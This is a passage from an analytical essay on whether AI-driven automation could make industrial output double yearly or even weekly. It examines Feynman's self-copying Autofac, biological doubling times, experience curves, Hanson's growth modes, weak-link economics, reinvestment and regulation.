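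Some equipment doesn't shrink well. A small machine needs a proportionally larger electric motor, which Feynman considers a minor problem. Ovens are harder to shrink because small ones lose heat faster. An oven a fifth of the size, with walls a fifth as thick, loses heat 25 times as fast relative to the heat it holds. Hardening small parts takes only a small oven, so Feynman can give it thicker walls.

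Heat loss matters much more for making steel. Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. If the mill melted five batches a day and each Autofac needed a new load of steel every month, one mill would supply 15,000 of them. The smallest group that could make its own steel would therefore weigh at least 750 tonnes. If the mill weighed as much as all the Autofacs it supplied, and took as much work per tonne to build, including it would raise the copying time from five weeks to ten.

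The Autofacs would also have to build bigger machines before they could make the mill's large parts. Since copying time rises with size, Feynman proposes doing most of the copying at the smallest scale, which could produce many small machines quickly, and moving to larger machines only at the end.

Each Autofac uses three kilowatts continuously. Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. If they supplied the power, making the power supply for each copy would take ten times as much energy as making the copy.

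### Steel and starter packs

Feynman estimates that the materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. He puts that last 2 percent in a one-kilogram "starter pack" supplied from outside. The lubricant, about another three kilograms, would also need a source.

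He imagines placing the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Ten doublings in the first year would give about a thousand Autofacs, and two more years would give a billion, which he estimates would be a third of the world's industrial capacity. Windmills and steel mills on the island would supply the power and metal, but the starter packs would come from elsewhere. For the last doubling alone, their makers would have to deliver about 500 million packs in five weeks. To keep up, the electronics industry would also have to double every five weeks, but chip plants now take years to build.

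A commenter on the post thought that Feynman underestimated how much of the work goes into making the starter pack. Feynman replied that he had taken the proportions from the American economy and that the pack is worth far more per kilogram than the steel. His reply supports the commenter's point, because the pack's small weight makes it easy to ship but is a poor measure of how much industry it takes to produce.

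Other commenters questioned whether steel could serve every purpose Feynman proposes for it. One pointed out that modern workshops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and are a major cost. Feynman answered that machinists used to cut steel with hardened steel, and that an Autofac could soften a worn tool, reshape it and harden it again. The commenter replied that this kind of tool steel itself requires uncommon metals. Motors pose a similar problem, since their cores usually consist of thin plates of special steel separated by insulation.

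In the same exchange, Feynman and the critic debated the broader question of whether simplifying a machine shop makes it grow faster. The critic argued that manufacturers use plastics and carbide because they are cheaper, so a shop without them would get less output from the same inputs. Feynman accepted some loss of efficiency as long as the products were worth more than the inputs, because his aim was to copy the shop as quickly as possible. Both points can be true, because steel tools wear out sooner and so reduce the Autofac's working time, while carbide tools make it depend on a supplier. The simpler design grows faster only if relying on the supplier would slow growth more than the extra wear does.

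Another commenter asked whether errors would build up if each Autofac made slightly less accurate tools than its parent. Feynman replied that toolmakers solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. His answer is convincing for metalwork, since every modern lathe descends from cruder ones, but it doesn't show how much time each generation of Autofacs would spend correcting errors.

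Several commenters doubted that AI could run the shop. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its robotic cells commonly ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to step in. Full automation would by definition remove this obstacle, leaving the problems of supply. Feynman himself thinks humanoid robots in existing factories may be the better route to machines that make machines.

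### What engineers have built

No machine yet makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The machines that come closest either assemble copies from ready-made modules or make only some of their own parts. The chapter *More Recent Developments* traces work from the simple blocks that Lionel Penrose built in the 1950s to programmable robots in 2003 and 2005. These systems can produce exact copies, but only slowly and in specially prepared surroundings.

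The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine from standard parts as a first step towards a self-copying workshop, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked. NASA didn't take its lunar factory any further either.

3D printers have come closer to making their own parts. RepRap, a family of open-source printers, can print many of its own plastic pieces, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. Alex Ellery is working on printing motors from materials available on the Moon. Will Langford and colleagues have proposed building robots from just 13 types of part, which makes assembly easier, although someone still has to manufacture the parts.

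Factories where robots help make robots are an older and more productive form of partial copying. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. The company expected to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. Like the printers, such a plant depends on other firms for its steel and chips.

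### Flies, rats and duckweed

Living things are the only systems known to double in days without a supply of manufactured parts. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use them to estimate how fast growth could become in its final stage, nanotechnology, when extremely small machines would build a wide range of larger structures. This stage would follow AI-directed human labour and robot factories.

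Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could go on to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their populations double in days. Rats, their more cautious example, take about six weeks. The argument from these animals to industry has four steps:

1. Animals with brains can double their numbers in days or weeks.
2. Engineers could make machines that copy themselves equally fast and respond to instructions.
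3. Those machines could stop copying themselves and build more complex machines, which would build others, until they could make everything in a modern economy.
4. All this building would add little to the time spent on copying.

Davidson and Hadshar discuss the first three steps. Their argument also needs the last one, because without it the small machines could double in days while the whole economy took months or years.

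The figures for animals are sound, but they exclude the production of food. Flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that plants or other animals have already made, much as a robot factory might be supplied with finished steel and motors. A fair comparison with an economy would include the fields that grow the food and the time that crops take.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited duckweed, which grows on sunlight, to argue that solar collectors can take less than a year to collect as much energy as it took to make them. But duckweed makes only more duckweed, and it doesn't need to mine ore or melt metal, because it is mostly water and gets its other materials from the air and from minerals dissolved in the pond.

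An organism's doubling time doesn't show how fast a system that makes turbines and chips could double, because no organism makes either. A turbine needs metals that stay strong in a stream of hot gas, and a chip needs hundreds of steps in extremely clean conditions. Even among living things, fast copying at a small scale doesn't always lead to fast construction at a large one. Many human cells can divide in about a day, but a baby takes nine months to form and then many years to grow up.

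Another commenter proposed connecting the two with "biorobots". Engineers would breed something like fruit flies, which can double their mass every one to three days, and then merge them into large working animals through a process like metamorphosis. The animals would build ordinary mines and factories. If the flies doubled every two days, one kilogram would become a million tonnes in 60 days, but this would require more than a million tonnes of food.

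Biorobots, if they worked, would supply labour rather than factories. Even with free labour and factories that never stop, output takes six months to double in Binder's calculations. An unlimited supply of biorobots couldn't shorten that time unless they also replaced the furnaces, power plants and machine tools with something that grew faster.

Commenters also disagreed about what to infer from the animals. Davidson and Hadshar call a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. One reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah doesn't set the top speed for a vehicle. The reader is right, but animals also don't guarantee that a system could double that fast unless it does what they do, which is turn food into more animals.

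Nanotechnology could in principle produce machines faster than large equipment can, by building them from molecules instead of casting and cutting parts. Freitas and Merkle say that machines able to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds could increase their total mass a millionfold in two and a half days. They expect ordinary large machines to need 2 to 20 years for the same increase. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each would last less than six hours, so their figure of two and a half days may allow for something else or contain an error.

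Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* think a superintelligent AI would skip most of the robot stage, and one of them suspects it could develop nanotechnology in a single laboratory within days. Bacteria can copy themselves very fast, but the assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed remains theoretical. Nobody has shown that such an assembler could make a turbine blade or a chip, or how long it would take.

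## Whether growth would speed up as it went on

Binder's growth rates stay constant because he assumes technology does. But industries usually get better at making things as they make more of them. If factories and robots became cheaper to build, they would repay their cost sooner, and each doubling would take less time than the last. Davidson and Hadshar argue that an economy that began by doubling once a year could eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss why this kind of self-reinforcing improvement may be more likely in physical industry than in software in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*

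### Experience curves

An experience curve shows how the unit cost of a product falls as its cumulative production, the total amount ever made, grows. The usual formula is

cost = c × X^(−w)

where X is cumulative production, and c and w are constants for each product. The cost halves each time X doubles 1/w times. For solar modules, for example, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite a fall of about 20 percent per doubling since the 1970s, so the cost halves after about three doublings.

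Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so in *The Industrial Explosion* they collect figures from other industries. Many of the figures come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013).

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
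| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

ARK Invest doesn't provide its raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier. The figure for the whole economy is based on cumulative research spending instead of production, so it applies to robots only if research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

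### From one year to three weeks

If output doubles once a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the six after that take just over 13 months. After 5.6 years, output is 4,096 (2¹²) times its starting level, and the next doubling takes just over three weeks.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until output doubles in about three weeks | Output by then (start = 1) | Energy use by then, if it grows with output |
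|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 16 | 0.3 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4,096 | about two-thirds of it |
| 5 | 9.4 | about 1 million | about 175 times as much |

Weekly doublings would come soon afterwards. In the middle case they would start 15 weeks later, when output would be 262,000 times its starting level. The same arithmetic gives infinite output after six years, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

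In two of the three cases, waste heat would do so before doublings took three weeks, because energy use would have to rise more than a thousandfold first. Output could grow somewhat more than energy use, but not a thousand times more. To reach three-week doublings within a thousandfold expansion, the doubling time would have to halve at least once every two and a half doublings. If solar panels on land supplied all the energy, it would have to halve about once every two doublings.

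Davidson and Hadshar see more room for acceleration because they start from the number of humanoid robots, which was below 100,000 when they wrote. They estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times as many. By then, the doubling time would be a few hours if it halved after every three doublings, or a few days if it halved after every five.

But a billionfold increase is possible only because there are so few robots today. The mines, steelworks and power plants that robots depend on already exist on a large scale, and they could grow only about a thousandfold. Over that range, the doubling time would fall to about five weeks if it halved with every three doublings, or to three months if it halved with every five. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that another type of capital could hold back growth if it improved more slowly than robots and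 nothing could replace it.

Established industries would also take longer to gain experience. An industry whose output has long grown by 3 percent a year has made about 33 times its current annual output over its history. If its output started doubling every year, its cumulative production would take 4.6 years to double and more than seven years to double three times, by which point annual output would be about 160 times as large as at the start. Steelmaking would therefore improve much later than robot-making, even if both followed the same experience curve.

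Scarcer ore would slow the acceleration further. In the model that the Foundation for American Innovation criticises, growth accelerates if the exponent α is greater than 1. Three doublings per halving correspond to an α of 1.33, and five to 1.2. If depletion alone would lower α from 1 to 0.8, learning at the slower rate would only bring it back to 1, and output would keep doubling once a year.

### Whether production causes the savings

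An experience curve shows that cost falls as cumulative production grows, but production may not cause the savings, which could come from research or from general progress over time. Suppose that a product's output has doubled every five years and its cost has halved every 15. If production caused the savings, doubling output every year would halve the cost in three years. If the savings came only with time, the cost would fall by 13 percent over the same period.

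Past data usually can't separate these explanations. Nagy and colleagues tested rival formulas on 62 technologies, using the early years of each series to forecast the later ones. Cumulative production gave the best forecasts, but time did nearly as well, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lower prices can also cause higher production, by attracting more buyers. Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of learning from production will generally be too high for reasons like this.

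The Second World War provides a better test, because military needs determined how much factories made, and production rose steeply and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied more than 500 American military products in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, along with monthly labour records for ships, aircraft and vehicles. Production of one vehicle, a Ford armoured car, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, while the labour needed per car kept falling. Overall, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time, with large differences between products.

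If the same split applied to the peacetime figures, halving costs through experience alone would take about six doublings instead of three. Output would then have to grow about 17-million-fold before it could double in three weeks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the trend over time includes ideas borrowed from other industries and improvements in the wider economy, which would also come faster if the whole economy grew faster and did more research.

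Several causes together cut the cost of solar modules from $29 to $1.08 per watt between 1980 and 2012, which is more than four halvings. Four halvings of an economy's doubling time would shorten it from a year to about three weeks. Kavlak and colleagues find that research and development contributed most to the fall in cost, followed by larger factories, and that learning on the job mattered less. Growing sales helped pay for the research and the factories, so production still mattered indirectly.

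Some of those gains would be hard to repeat. The typical factory's annual capacity grew from 1 megawatt to 1,000, and building a second factory of the same size doesn't bring the same savings as building a larger one. The modules' efficiency rose from 8 to 15 percent, and even a perfect panel would be less than seven times as efficient as a 15 percent one. New designs can bring other savings, as Binder's thin plastic panels would, but an old experience curve doesn't show when engineers will find them.

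Costs can also rise with experience. A speaker at a National Academies workshop gave the examples of American and French nuclear reactors and the Lockheed TriStar airliner.

### Whether cheaper machines would mean faster growth

Many past savings came from using less labour, but labour would already be cheap in a fully automated economy. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of the Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo ships of the Second World War, in which the labour needed per ship fell mostly because the yards installed more capital. Shipbuilders gained from this because wages were high, but in an automated economy the extra capital could lengthen payback times.

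Binder's historical tables show the same effect on a larger scale. Added capital more than halved the economy's maximum growth rate between 1947 and 2017, despite seventy years of experience. An automated economy would have reason to aim its research at saving capital instead, but past experience curves don't measure how well that would work.

There is some evidence that rapid growth in demand can lead plants to use capital as well as labour more efficiently. Ilzetzki finds in *Learning by Necessity* that wartime aircraft plants raised their total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labour combined) when government orders increased. The gains were largest in plants that were short of capacity. An industrial boom would create many such shortages, but the study doesn't show that plants could repeat the gains through ten or twenty doublings of output.

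Even if capital became much cheaper, it might take just as long to build. With a 15-month payback time and a three-month construction delay, output doubles in 53 weeks. If the payback time falls to one-sixteenth of that but the delay stays the same, output still takes more than eight weeks to double. The delay would also have to fall to one-sixteenth, or less than six days, for output to double in just over three weeks.

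Production doesn't necessarily get faster as it gets cheaper. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes the cost per transistor as falling exponentially over time, but an advanced chip still takes about three months to make, in a plant that takes years to build. Factories might make cheap, identical parts that robots could assemble quickly, and smaller machines could generally copy themselves faster. But making more of the existing machines wouldn't necessarily lead to these design changes.

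### Designing faster machines first

AI could avoid most of these limits by inventing much faster machines before industry grows. Davidson and Hadshar think this is possible, and give advanced nanotechnology as an example. But they expect some research to wait until industry expands, because the experiments need more equipment.

Suppose researchers designed a set of machines that could make all its own parts, materials and energy supply, and could double in size every three weeks. If it started at a millionth of the size of the existing economy, it would match the economy after 20 doublings, or about 60 weeks. Nine weeks earlier, it would be only an eighth as large. People could therefore see it grow from a small fraction of the economy to the same size within a few months, while it was still far below the limit set by waste heat.

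This route to three-week doublings is more plausible than experience alone, because it doesn't require a thousandfold expansion first. But it depends on a design that doesn't exist, and existing factories would have to build the first machines. Lafond and colleagues cite research showing that technologies can improve significantly before anyone sells them, so improvement doesn't always require large-scale production. However, the National Academies speaker said that solar costs in Japan fell only slightly during basic research and development, and dropped quickly once substantial funding went into applied research.

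AI could design and simulate much faster than people, but it would still have to test whether a bearing wears out or a solar film survives the weather. It might learn more from each test. If it learned ten times as much from every robot built, it could reach the same cost with a tenth as many robots, which would save just over three doublings. In the middle case, that would roughly halve the doubling time once. After that, the doubling time would keep halving every three doublings, as before, unless AI also found ways of learning that people would never have found.

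### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, arrives at economic doubling times of a few weeks without considering machines. He fits a curve to estimates of world output over the past two million years and divides history into eras, or "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. He treats the growth of animal brains as an even earlier mode.

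| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If another mode sped up growth by one of these three factors, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, according to a May 2000 revision of the paper. The forecast is less precise than these close figures suggest, because a second model in the same revision fits the data almost as well and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, the abstract said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, not years.

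The forecast rests on very few cases. If brain size is excluded because it does not measure economic output, history contains only two speed-ups, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The whole series has 54 data points, and only two are from before 10,000 BC, both rough population estimates based mainly on genetics. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson himself writes that the causes of faster growth so far "can be counted on the fingers of one hand".

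The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years is also an extrapolation, because the world economy has never doubled in less than 15 years. Hanson attributes this to a gradual change from farming to industry, with industry's contribution overtaking the older mode's only in 2020. By his formula, output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then, but growth has slowed since the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975. If the industrial mode is slower than he estimated, the same speed-ups would lead to a slower next mode, with a doubling time of three to six weeks if industry's is 15 years.

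*A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record could also show continuous acceleration rather than a series of modes, and Open Philanthropy modelled it that way. Continuous models have their own problems, because they predict infinite output on a particular date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth between 1300 and 1950 pointed to a date in the late twentieth century. A 1960 paper in *Science* fitted a similar curve to world population, and its title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

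Hanson's eras are evidence that growth can speed up more than a hundredfold, which most people living beforehand would have found hard to believe. But each change took at least decades to spread, and none required factories to copy themselves in two weeks. Hanson concedes it is hard to see in detail how the world economy could grow that fast. He suggests that computers replacing most human labour might cause the next change, and cites models in which output then doubles in about a year, or much less.

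## Work that stays human and output that people consume

The estimates of yearly or faster doubling depend on machines doing all the work of production and on owners reinvesting most of what the machines make. Many economists doubt that either would happen. Some expect that a few tasks will need people for decades and will limit growth in the rest of the economy. Others ask who would buy so much output, and whether governments and the public would let factories spread so quickly.

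### Weak links

Suppose a building firm spends half its money on framing houses and half on wiring them. Robots then do ten times as much framing, while the electricians do the same amount of wiring. If each house needs one frame and one set of wiring, the firm completes no more houses than before. If it can redesign its houses to use more framing and less wiring, it completes somewhat more.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5 and framing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wiring, builders use about 5 percent more framing for each unit of wiring. For two equally important tasks, the standard formula is

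output = (½·a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·b^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where a and b are the amounts of each task relative to the start. In the table, wiring stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Output if framing grows tenfold | Output if framing grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the tasks that are not automated limit total output, however much the automated tasks produce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these limiting tasks "weak links". They calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

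Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is low. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Firms bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster, as expected if computing is a poor substitute for everything else.

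### Slow growth on the way to full automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so growth speeds up as they take over more tasks. They also take over research, which leads to better machines and further automation.

The model starts with one of two automation rates. Machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, or 4 percent if the whole economy follows the computer industry. Both rates rise over time in the model. If they stayed constant, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about 41 years at the lower rate or 17 years at the higher one.

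In the January 2026 draft, with a σ of 0.5, output at the slower pace is 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than if growth had not accelerated. The March version lowers σ to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 falls to 13 percent. At the faster pace, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises the growth rate at the faster pace to 13 percent.

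The historical rate of automation is the least certain part of this work, and Jones and Tonetti call it the key "weak link" in their results in the January draft. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the past century. Their estimates for the past imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

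Even if their forecasts are right, they cover the approach to full automation, not growth after it. When machines can do every task, growth explodes in this model too. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. But the two sides also disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining work.

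Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, makes this disagreement explicit. The blogger expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour by about 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ would no longer matter much. The 2030 date depends on AI's rapid progress at mental tasks carrying over to physical ones, the assumption that most needs evidence.

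### Which tasks physical growth needs

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Factories need wiring, and their owners may need to negotiate deals, but steel output can double without more kindergarten teachers. Binder likewise argues that the growth of an automated economy doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

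Jobs that people still do, such as care and teaching, could slow GDP growth. As goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on these services, where output grows slowly. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, can keep measured growth low while the output of steel and electricity grows rapidly.

Binder's calculations already treat every input as a weak link, because they assume that each product requires its inputs in fixed proportions. The modelled economy still grows exponentially because it can make more of every input. A weak link stops growth only if the economy can't make more of it, and human labour is the clearest example.

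### If one task in 20 stays human

Binder responds to the weak-links argument by saying that people who lose their old jobs can take up the remaining work. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that someone would probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

The arithmetic works if each task employs the same number of people. When 5 workers in every 100 do the remaining task, moving all 100 into it provides 20 times as much of it. Jones and Tonetti reach a lower figure for the same situation. If machines did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Their formula keeps the amount of human work on the remaining tasks constant, while Binder moves everyone into them. Putting the two together gives

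highest possible output = m × 20^(σ/(1−σ))

where m is how many times as much human work goes into the remaining tasks.

| Share of displaced workers who move into the remaining work | m | Highest output, fixed proportions | Highest output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| A tenth | 2.9 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Half | 10.5 | 10.5 | 38 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 72 |

Binder cautiously assumes no substitution between tasks, but optimistically assumes that every worker can move into the work that still needs people. Many could not. Accountants would have to learn to wire a factory, although AI could coach them through it. They would also have to get to the site, and new plants would be built near ore, sunlight and ports, often far from where most people live. People could supervise machines remotely, but manual work that no robot can do needs a person on site.

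Workers would also have to switch jobs as fast as the machines multiplied. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, and half of all workers would have to move into the remaining task in the last year. At one doubling every four weeks, the same growth takes 17 weeks, and half of all workers would have to change jobs in the last four. Engineers would have only those 17 weeks to automate the tasks that still needed automating. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for Binder's yearly doubling but much less so for a flash economy.

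Extra workers don't shorten a task that takes a person a fixed time. Suppose a human inspector has to spend two weeks testing each new plant before it opens. By the formula for construction delays, this would lengthen a 45-week doubling time to about 46 weeks, but a 3.6-week doubling time to almost five weeks.

If nobody ever automated the last tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at them. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 percent a year. Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. For physical growth, the relevant weak links would be those at mines, factories, power plants and building sites.

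### Who would buy the output

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that growth needs consumers as well as producers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more of it, production would exceed consumption, profits would collapse, and investors would be left with something like China's empty cities. Even rich people, such as the comedian Jay Leno with his many more cars than most people could afford, run out of uses for goods because they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy them.

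The same essay accepts that shortfalls in total demand are temporary and that governments and central banks can correct them, which weakens its objection. Binder adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand for ordinary goods could therefore absorb at least three doublings of output, if people had the money to pay.

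If machines did most of the work, wages might not give people the money to buy what the economy made. Jones suggests more redistribution, since a world transformed by AI would have an enormous income to share. If governments didn't redistribute that income, the owners of machines would decide what the economy made, and they might prefer more machines to more houses for other people.

If output doubled every year, it would rise tenfold in just over three years. In a flash economy that would take 13 weeks, and people could hardly choose, receive and find room for ten times as many goods so quickly. Most of the output would have to go elsewhere, such as to armies or back into factories. In Critch's story, AI-run firms trade with one another and need no human customers. Steel used to build another steelworks counts as physical output even if no person ever benefits from it. But human investors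 would pay for the steelworks only if they expected someone to want the steel eventually, so a fall in expected demand could stop a boom long before ore or energy ran out.

### How much owners would reinvest

In Binder's economy, reinvesting half of output instead of all of it raises the doubling time from 10.5 months to about 20, and the supply of goods and services to people also doubles about every 20 months. His allowances for poorer ores and construction delays would raise the doubling time further, to roughly 26 months.

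The table shows how much reinvestment matters in the 10.5-month economy. The shares exclude what owners spend on replacing worn-out capital.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time | Output after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 months | 52 |
| Half | 21 months | 7.2 |
| A fifth | 4.4 years | 2.2 |

People could still consume much more than they do now. If Americans doubled their consumption while output grew eightfold, consumption would fall from 80 percent of output to 20 percent, leaving the rest for new capital. People would sacrifice consumption mainly at the start of a boom, when output was still close to today's level.

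Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, calculate how much saving fast growth requires. They call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30 percent in a year, which implies a doubling about every 2.6 years. In their simplest model, this happens if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output saved and c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. They estimate that c is about $15,000, so people would have to save at least 20 percent, which is in line with past saving in Western countries. The result is sensitive to that cost. If c were $100,000, they would have to save about 75 percent.

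Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays reduce growth only slightly, but their growth threshold is much slower than a yearly doubling, and delays matter more as growth speeds up. *GATE* (2025), a later simulation of AI automation, also includes costs for expanding computing and other capital quickly.

Binder expects rivalry to keep reinvestment high. A company or country that consumed half its output would fall behind one that reinvested everything, and in the table the gap is sevenfold after five years. He adds that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

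Rivalry could also slow growth, because output spent on weapons can't be used to build factories. A state that spent half its output on drones and shells would grow no faster than one whose citizens consumed the same half. A state that expected a war in ten years would do best to build factories first and weapons later, but if it feared an attack next month, it would need the weapons now. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect more investment than today, but a weaker reason to expect nearly full reinvestment.

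### Law and public consent

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think preventing it would generally take lasting cooperation among all countries, and perhaps control over many separate developers, because the rewards for using AI would be large and the cost of training it keeps falling. Binder makes a similar argument about factories. If one American state banned the robots, the builders would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base.

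Factories are easier to control than software, however. A government can easily spot a steelworks, refuse it land and cut off its electricity. Countries that wanted to host the boom would also need imported machinery at first, some of which only one company makes, such as ASML's machines for printing advanced chips. The falling cost of training AI doesn't help a country that can't buy the equipment to make chips.

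Even so, one willing country might be enough if it had the machinery, energy and ore. Suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's industry allowed full automation while output everywhere else stayed the same. If its output doubled every year, it would match the rest of the world in less than seven years. If it doubled every four weeks, that would take about 27 weeks. A ban elsewhere would delay growth and, if output doubled yearly, give other countries years to respond.

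Laws can also create weak links by requiring people to do work that machines could do. If officials had to approve every new factory and had enough staff to approve only 1,000 a year, the economy could add only 1,000 factories a year, however quickly robots built them. Better AI would not remove this limit unless lawmakers changed the rule. Binder's recipes come from American plants that already had to meet safety and environmental laws, so they include much of the cost of complying, but they don't include a limit on how many plants may open.

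The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, as a precedent. The foundation replies that China started from a much lower base, and that a person can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. Industry would have to override property rights on a large scale to grow at the pace Erdil and Besiroglu consider.

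This forecast is about politics and doesn't show that such growth is physically impossible. But even in Critch's story, courts and governments could stop the machines during the first months, while the machines still depend on deals with existing companies.

### How quickly firms would adopt the machines

Binder expects firms to take on AI workers much as they would hire skilled people, which would be faster than the spread of cars or railways. He notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. That is good evidence for office work, where a firm can start using AI without building anything, but weaker evidence for a steelworks, which would need new machines and might have to stop production while crews installed them.

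Jones gives two examples of slower change. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating that task didn't replace them. In both examples, machines could do only part of a job, and adoption could be faster once machines can do all of it.

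### Possible and likely

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could speed up even if extra capital brought diminishing returns, because AI could do research as well as production. They find that with AI doing the research, growth would accelerate as long as the exponent α on capital was above 0.68, rather than above 1. That threshold relies on an estimate of how much past research raised productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return on research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Binder's yearly doubling doesn't depend on either view, because he assumes no research.

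Grilo commented on Forethought's interview that Binder shows what is possible but says little about how likely it is. That comment applies to all these questions. An input-output table can show how much steel a power plant needs, but not whether voters will allow the plant or its owners will reinvest the profits.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They warn against much confidence in that estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The estimate is also for growth of 30 percent a year. A flash economy that doubled every four weeks would grow by more than that in any two weeks, so the estimate does not apply to a flash economy.
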